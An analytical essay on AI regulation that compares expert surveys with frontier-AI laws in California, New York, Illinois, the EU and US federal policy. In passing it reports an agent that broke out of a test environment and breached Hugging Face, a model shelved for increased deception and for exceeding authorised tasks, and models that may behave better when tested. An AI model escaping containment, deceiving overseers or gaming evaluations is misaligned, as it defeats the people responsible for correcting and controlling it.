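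The ratings may depend a lot on who gives them. In June 2024, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had announced the October paper, rated an earlier list of 37 measures. Red-line thresholds and spending on safety were in their top five, but neither was in the top three for the larger and more varied panel. This is only weak evidence, because the group was very small and the question was slightly different. No measure on the earlier list got an "extremely effective" rating from a majority of the 15.

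A more serious limitation is that Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. This was a sensible way to isolate the measures' value, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong with regulation. The experts also judged effectiveness without weighing costs, so an expert who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk might still have opposed it. People from industry, who might have known most about the practical difficulties, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

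### What experts wanted laboratories to do

TIME compared the October paper's proposals with an older survey on a different question, what laboratories trying to build AGI should do. For that survey, published in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About half of them worked at AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

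On average, 85% of respondents supported each statement. The most popular statements, each with 98% support, included calls for dangerous-capability evaluations, independent audits and restrictions on how people use powerful models. Even the least popular statement, that laboratories should notify each other before deploying a powerful model, had a positive average score.

The table matches the October paper's main measures with the closest items in the two surveys. The matches are approximate. The percentages are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks. "Not a priority" means the measure was not among the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommend.

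| October paper | Uuk and colleagues | Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Incident reports and security information, 70–91% | Reporting accidents and near misses, 1.7 |
| Access for regulators before deployment | Risk assessments, 70–86%; independent audits, 62–87% | Risk assessments, 1.9; independent audits, 1.8 |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Not rated |
| If-then commitments | Red lines set by a third party, 51–78% | Pausing development if dangerous capabilities appear, 1.6 |
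| A third of research budgets for safety | Share of staff and computing power, not a priority | Share of staff, 1.7 |
| Access controls | Identity checks, not a priority | Identity checks, 1.4 |
| Security against state-level hackers | Advanced information security, not a priority | Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies', 1.4 |
| Registration and monitoring | Registering large training runs, not a priority | Registering large training runs, 1.1 |
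| Licensing and liability | Not rated | Not rated |

The resemblance TIME noticed holds for testing, incident reporting and pauses, but not for licensing or liability. It is also weaker independent support than it may seem, because the respondents included Russell and Hadfield, who later co-wrote the October paper.

The 2023 survey is weak evidence that the measures work. Schuett and colleagues asked what laboratories should do, not whether a given practice would reduce terrorism, discrimination or loss of control, and they did not ask for reasons. They suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised the level of agreement. One statement, for example, said that laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Two people can agree with that and still disagree about whether any particular model has such capabilities. Schuett and colleagues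 also chose experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew.

### Revealing a danger and restricting it

Some of the October paper's measures, such as incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection and registration, reveal dangers. Others, such as licences, pauses and access controls, restrict what developers or users may do.

In the 2023 survey, experts supported pausing development more than registering training runs, so they did not always prefer measures that reveal information to measures that restrict AI. But when Uuk and colleagues asked about each risk separately, all five measures that passed 60% agreement for every risk were ones that reveal information. The two clearest restrictions among the eight priorities were red-line thresholds and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Agreement on each fell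 to 51% for at least one risk, although filters reached 84% for another.

The experts' comments help to explain the gap. A filter can look for computer code that resembles malware, but many experts doubted that it could recognise discrimination or a threat to democracy. Several thought that limiting a model's autonomy or its use of software tools could help a lot against attacks on infrastructure but less against bias, which does not depend on advanced capabilities.

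More generally, this pattern is likely because different dangers depend on different things, so a restriction aimed at one may not reduce another. Cutting an agent off from the internet may contain it, but does nothing for a job applicant the agent has unfairly rejected. An office that collects incident reports could learn of both the escape and the rejection. The pattern has exceptions. Strong information security is a restriction, but it helps against both theft and escape, as the earlier comparison of recommendations and risks showed.

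Revealing measures do not transfer perfectly either, because the same procedure may need quite different expertise for each risk. In the AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals*, a single risk assessment may include both safety testing and disparate impact testing, which checks whether a system disadvantages a particular group. Someone skilled at finding racial bias in a hiring tool may not know how to test whether a model can copy itself. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and say that audits could also catch AI systems subverting human control, which audits have not yet done.

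Some harms are also difficult to report. Experts in the 2024 survey compared incident reporting with the successful system in aviation, but some thought it would work less well for bias and damage to democracy. A plane crash is an obvious incident, but a slow loss of trust in elections or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never produce one.

Bengio has since separated the study of some risks from others. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second in a series that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. In his foreword, he explains that the new edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. He adds that the narrower scope complements other work, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. This suggests that one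 body may struggle to study all the risks well, but it is consistent with "not a question of either/or", since different bodies can study different risks at the same time.

### When a measure misses its target

A measure can fail even against the one risk its supporters have in mind. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and nine colleagues, all at Stanford, examines four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. One of the nine, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the 2024 survey. The paper finds that proposals for regulating AI tend to have two faults.

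The first fault, which Guha and colleagues call regulatory mismatch, is a poor fit between a rule and the harm it is meant to reduce. Their main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without a scientific background used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to make them. Reports like this encouraged calls to license or restrict large language models. Guha and colleagues found much the same advice on Wikipedia. A terrorist without access to a large open model could also use a smaller or proprietary one, so controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might achieve more.

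Their judgement concerned the chatbots of 2023, and the case for restricting a model is stronger if it offers much more than a library does. But their method is still right, because a government can't know whether a restriction will reduce a risk without comparing the model with whatever else a malicious person could use.

The second fault is a conflict between values. To find out whether a system discriminates, officials need data about people's race or sex, but privacy rules discourage them from collecting it. When the US government told federal agencies to assess racial disparities in their work, 21 of 25 agencies reported problems with data. This conflict complicates the idea of shared solutions in a way that the October paper does not consider, because it is between two present harms, discrimination and loss of privacy, and does not depend on whether extinction is likely.

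Measures that reveal risks also have problems. Guha and colleagues warn that registration criteria may not track risk, and that no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. Experts in the 2024 survey rated audits highly, but they were assuming a competent regulator, so their ratings don't address this lack of capacity.

Even so, these critics do not reject the measures that the surveyed experts liked best. They recommend reporting adverse events, much as doctors and drug companies report side effects, and want the government to explore ways of overseeing independent auditors. Support for incident reporting from both sceptics of regulation and a panel weighted towards AI safety is probably the best available evidence for any single item in the October paper.

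Who receives the information also matters. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which informs the public, from registration, which informs the government. The October paper relies mainly on informing regulators, which helps little when the government is misusing AI. Public inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, which some American rules already require, would help more. A family accused of fraud by a tax office could at least find out that an AI system had been involved.

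### A veto needs a good test

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider the most commonly proposed form of licensing, which is modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They call it approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The threat of a veto makes companies test more carefully, and the tests give the regulator grounds for its decision.

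This works for medicines partly because a drug is a particular molecule, the regulator knows which company is developing it, and clinical trials are hard to hide. Researchers also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens by studying large numbers of patients.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs fresh approval. A drug that fails its trials is usually harmless once it is shelved, but someone could steal and use an AI model that its developer never released. Regulators may see only some of a company's tests, and a model may behave better during a test than afterwards. Nobody can calculate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the lack of established indicators of catastrophic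 risk and the difficulty of enforcing the rules may be the most important obstacles.

Their argument applies better to some of the dangers in the October paper than to others. Hacking is fairly close to the medical case, since AISI could set GPT-6.2 Astra the same task 12 times and count its successes. A regulator could also compare a hiring program's decisions on thousands of applicants. Loss of control fits worst, because researchers have no agreed warning sign to measure and the model might conceal the problem. Licensing based on test results is therefore least reliable against the danger that seems to have been the main reason for proposing it. The later decision to place the burden of proof on developers partly solves this.

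Enforcement would still take a large and persistent organisation. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their research once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable existed for AI.

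Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. The United States began regulating most medicines in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 began requiring proof that drugs worked. Each stage drew on scientific advances and experience with the weaker rules before it. Regulators could similarly learn from AI reporting requirements which failures occur and what to test for. This is a good argument for introducing measures that reveal such information before requiring approval.

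The first and last of those drug laws were 56 years apart. Gradual learning is reasonable for biased software or ordinary fraud, where early mistakes hurt people but leave time to improve the rules. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it may not suit the most severe risks, which could create conditions that are hard to escape and may call for stricter regulation from the start. A government that heeded this warning would have to restrict some systems before it had a reliable test for them, and accept that it would sometimes stop a harmless one.

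## What governments and companies adopted, risk by risk

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating frontier AI. Much as Carpenter and Ezell suggested, the states started by requiring developers to disclose information rather than by giving any official a veto. These laws address misuse and loss of control together, as the October 2023 paper did. Lawmakers dealt with discrimination and workplace surveillance in separate laws, and they have done very little about concentration of power.

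There is little evidence that the October paper caused any of this. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's SB 53 implements a June 2025 report by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill. Bengio and colleagues may have influenced the people who wrote such documents, but that is a guess. It is safer to say that a measure resembles one of their recommendations than that the paper led to it.

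### Two lists at Bletchley Park

Governments distinguished misuse from problems of control in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November 2023, eight days after the paper's release. They warned that substantial risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

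The signatories also called fairness, privacy, human oversight and the reduction of bias critically important, but the agenda for action at the end of the declaration covers only frontier AI. That agenda is to build shared evidence about the risks and develop policies in each country to deal with them. The declaration does not mention surveillance or concentration of power. It was unlikely to condemn surveillance by governments, because China, Saudi Arabia and the United States all had to agree to the text. It comes closest to addressing inequality between countries in a passage on bridging the "digital divide" and helping developing countries build AI capacity.

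The declaration therefore resembles the October paper on misuse and loss of control but differs from it on the other dangers. Britain had chosen those two subjects for the summit before the paper came out, so the paper is not why they appear in the declaration.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China had joined the declaration but is not on the list.

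Britain and the United States both set up government bodies to test models. Britain's AISI has examined autonomy as well as hacking and biology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with developers. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the focus of these agreements as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are mainly misuse concerns. Both bodies have had access to models before deployment, as the October paper recommended, but they depend on the companies' consent and cannot stop a release.

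The division made at Bletchley Park also shaped the main international review of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the declaration in explaining why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on emerging risks. They acknowledge that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2025 edition also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, but neither is in the new contents list. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the new edition reviews concentration of power, but none of its section headings mentions the subject.

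Besides misuse and loss of control, the narrower report still has sections on jobs, which the October paper does not discuss, and on human autonomy. Critics cannot attribute the choice of subjects to the October authors alone. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, but so was Narayanan, and Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Bengio, who chaired the work, wrote that the change followed extensive consultation.

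### What counts as a catastrophe

The three state laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a figure Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in 2023. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This approach is close to the October paper's advice to concentrate on a few very powerful systems and spare everyone else.

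The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
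- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

The entry on weapons covers misuse, and the entry on evading control covers loss of control. The entry on unsupervised crimes covers both, because it applies whether a criminal launched the agent or the agent acted on its own. That entry is the clearest case of a law following the October paper in treating the two dangers together.

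However, the wording leaves a gap. If a criminal used a model to attack hospitals and personally directed each step, the criminal would be supervising it, so the attack might not count no matter how many people died. This gap is shrinking in practice because agents increasingly do such work from a single instruction, and a criminal who wants speed has little reason to check every step. The requirement of a single incident would also normally exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as discrimination across a million job applications or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

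Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they will do about that risk and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company must send officials a summary of any assessment of these risks. California has the same requirement, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Covering internal models partly answers the objection that tests just before deployment come too late to catch a dangerous agent inside a laboratory.

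New York lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must follow the framework it has written, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The October paper proposed company promises as a stopgap, but in New York they have become a large part of the regulation.

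The three laws differ mainly in timing and outside scrutiny. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and, for California's deadlines, on Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
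| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes, with an anonymous reporting process |

Only California's law is in force, so most of these duties have not yet affected anyone, and it is too early to judge whether they work.

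Experts rated incident reporting among the best measures, but New York's law requires it for few incidents. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

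These rules might not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its agent broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The rule would be much more useful if it covered such near misses, and New York's office could add that requirement by regulation, without a new law.

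The public will also see little of what developers report. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from New York's freedom of information rules, and companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. From 2028 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary. These limits protect information that thieves or foreign governments could use, but outsiders will have to rely on the office's judgement.

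Employees are another source of information. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the California law with providing secure reporting channels and requiring employers to tell workers their rights, but judges the protections inadequate overall. Illinois will require large developers to send monthly updates to an employee who reports a concern and quarterly summaries to the company's directors. New York's frontier law will not protect whistleblowers, although other employment laws may.

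Illinois's audits add outside scrutiny that the other two states lack. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. But an auditor may notice that a promised test never took place, which officials could not learn from reading the company's website.

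New York also requires something like registration. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its owners. The statement covers the developer, not each model, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Officials cannot reject a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is much weaker than the licensing that Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to require.

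An analysis for the California Legislature lists Encode among the sponsors of California's SB 53. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, the organisation had asked Congress for licensing and for tests of bias, but SB 53 includes neither. After the 2024 veto, the bill's sponsors may have concluded that transparency was the most they could get.

*California SB 53* (2025) focuses on the largest developers, but legislators warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. The self-replication experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model suggest that legislators may need to revisit the question soon.

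### Europe's four risks

The European Union's AI Act also sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

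The code also covers both misuse and loss of control. Because it includes manipulation, it is closer than the American laws to the October paper, which warned of "customized mass manipulation". Discrimination is not one of the four risks that the code requires companies to assess, although Uuk and colleagues had included it in the list of risks they drew from the AI Act. It could still be covered, because developers must consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But companies have much more discretion over risks they must identify themselves than over the four.

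### Washington responds to hacking first

US federal law requires less of AI developers than it did soon after the paper appeared in October 2023. President Biden's executive order that month imposed testing and reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In May, officials considered requiring government clearance before companies could release some frontier models. The National Law Review reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the FDA's review of medicines. On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the executive order.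 He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the earlier version allowed up to 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI.

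Trump's explanation for cancelling the May signing fits the October paper's warning about countries that cut corners to stay ahead. The shorter review may still be safe, since a competent team may be able to find most serious hacking abilities in 30 days.

The June order is almost entirely about misuse. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber defences. These measures resemble the research on resilience that Bengio and colleagues added in the *Science* version. The order has no equivalent measures for loss of control, and a model that resisted correction would not qualify for review if it was mediocre at hacking.

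Loss of control has since entered the debate in Congress. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for the bill to cover AI containment, Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

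The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. That is much stronger enforcement than any of the three states adopted. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI. The federal auditing and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

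That exchange determines whether a federal law would strengthen protection. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Illinois has tried to protect its audits by accepting a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as rigorous.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. By early December, Congress had passed neither this bill nor any of the proposals to ban superintelligence.

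"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" urged governments to prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize", but the White House acted on hacking after Mythos, and members of Congress proposed rules on containment after an agent had escaped. Reacting afterwards has worked so far only because neither event was a catastrophe.

### Promises and halts

The international basis for company commitments is an agreement at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, in which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises closely resemble the if-then commitments in the October 2023 paper. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, although most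 risk management remained voluntary.

Two halts in late 2026 show how far these promises affect what companies do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

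This was a real consequence of a test result. It went beyond the October paper in one respect, because OpenAI acted on how the model behaved, while Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to act on dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond. Bengio and colleagues had asked for independent scrutiny, and outsiders would have had to rely on the company and the press to learn how badly the model had failed.

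OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although the model, with its safeguards off, could hack into AISI's hardest test network. The two decisions are consistent, because a company has few safeguards for a disobedient model but can put filters on a skilled hacking model, though those filters may not be good enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Because no test result triggered it, the delay was a precaution rather than an if-then commitment.

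The same announcement contained something closer to an if-then commitment on misuse. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Customers can see whether the company releases a model, though not whether it has begun a training run. Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

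The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it depends on a model of how AI progress works, though it is still useful for judging what one company can achieve alone. The delay may give Anthropic's engineers time to fix problems, but it gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

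State law could make such promises easier to check. From January 2027, New York can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it. But a company can end a halt whenever it likes if it leaves that halt out of its framework.

### Lawsuits and budgets

The new frontier laws create little of the liability that the October paper recommended. Illinois and New York let the attorney general seek penalties but give injured people no new right to sue. New York's law leaves existing legal rights intact, and plaintiffs are now suing AI companies under older laws.

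Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

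The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI is responsible for the alleged harms. If the states win, companies will have a stronger financial reason to test products for foreseeable harms. But most of the alleged victims were ordinary users, and their injuries do not fit neatly under misuse, loss of control or concentration of power. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, there may be no criminal misusing it, and its developer can still switch it off. The suits therefore test liability for present harms, and their outcome will show little about how a court would handle an agent that escaped and caused damage in several countries.

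Governments have adopted the demand on research spending less than any other. New York requires a framework covering ten subjects, from thresholds to cybersecurity, but not research budgets. The June 2026 executive order does not set a share of research spending for safety either. Unless companies have to publish the figures, nobody outside a company can check whether it spends 30% or 3% of its research budget on safety.

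The available evidence is indirect. The estimate in the *Science* version counts publications, but companies also do safety work that they never publish. It would also be hard to decide what counts as safety spending, as Anthropic's delay shows. Leaving a training run idle for six weeks could be expensive, and a company might reasonably count the cost as safety spending, even though the money would not pay for any research. Engineers who improve a model's ability to follow instructions make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count their salaries as spending on either safety or commercial development.

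Public money has gone mainly to oversight and cyber defence. The June draft in Congress would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, less than a third of the price of one billion-dollar supercomputer of the kind the October paper mentions. Under the executive order, officials are to check whether existing grants could support research on finding software flaws. In New York, the large developers will pay for the office that supervises them, which is a sensible way to fund a regulator but does not pay for alignment research.

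### Surveillance, inequality and concentrated power

Protection against surveillance is strongest in the European Union, where the AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025. The Act bans social scoring that leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It also bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. It forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

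Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

These rules would forbid some of what the police might do in the earlier example of a government that tracks likely protesters. An intelligence service that read citizens' messages could probably rely on the national security exemption. The prohibitions still come much closer to remedying state surveillance than anything in the October paper, and because they restrict uses of AI, they also cover systems much smaller than a frontier model.

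The European Union has been slower to protect people from unfair decisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Legislators were evidently still willing to act on present harms, at least obvious ones that few companies would defend.

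In the United States, more legislation has addressed present harms than catastrophic ones. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes a surge of state legislation on issues including algorithmic discrimination and workplace surveillance, and reports that Connecticut passed a bill in May with safeguards for AI in employment. This is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings had crowded out present harms, at least in state legislatures, though the number of laws doesn't show how well they protect people.

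The federal government has resisted some of these laws. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. A December 2025 executive order had told officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to a new litigation task force. The Senate had previously voted 99 to 1 against a broad federal override of state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI and kept general privacy and civil rights laws. Victims of biased hiring software would therefore have lost less protection under the draft than people relying on a state's frontier law.

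The frontier laws offer almost no protection against a government that misuses AI, because all three exclude lawful activity by the federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion may be a way to avoid a constitutional conflict, since states have limited power over federal agencies. But developers still need not assess the danger of a lawful federal surveillance or weapons programme, and a government that wanted such a programme could change the law to permit it.

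Federal testing could even add to the government's power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported much of the June 2026 order but warned that the National Security Agency's discretion over which models to examine could let officials "weaponize" it. CBN reported his remark while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The testing is voluntary, which limits both this danger and the protection it provides.

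California came closest to spreading access to AI. SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing service that would expand safe and equitable AI research. If California builds it, universities and small developers could do work that now requires renting capacity from large companies. But the law commits the state only to a design, and even that depends on later funding, according to the California Legislature.

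Only the ownership rule in New York's frontier law shows who controls the developers. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of at least half its shares, and many large technology companies have no such owner.
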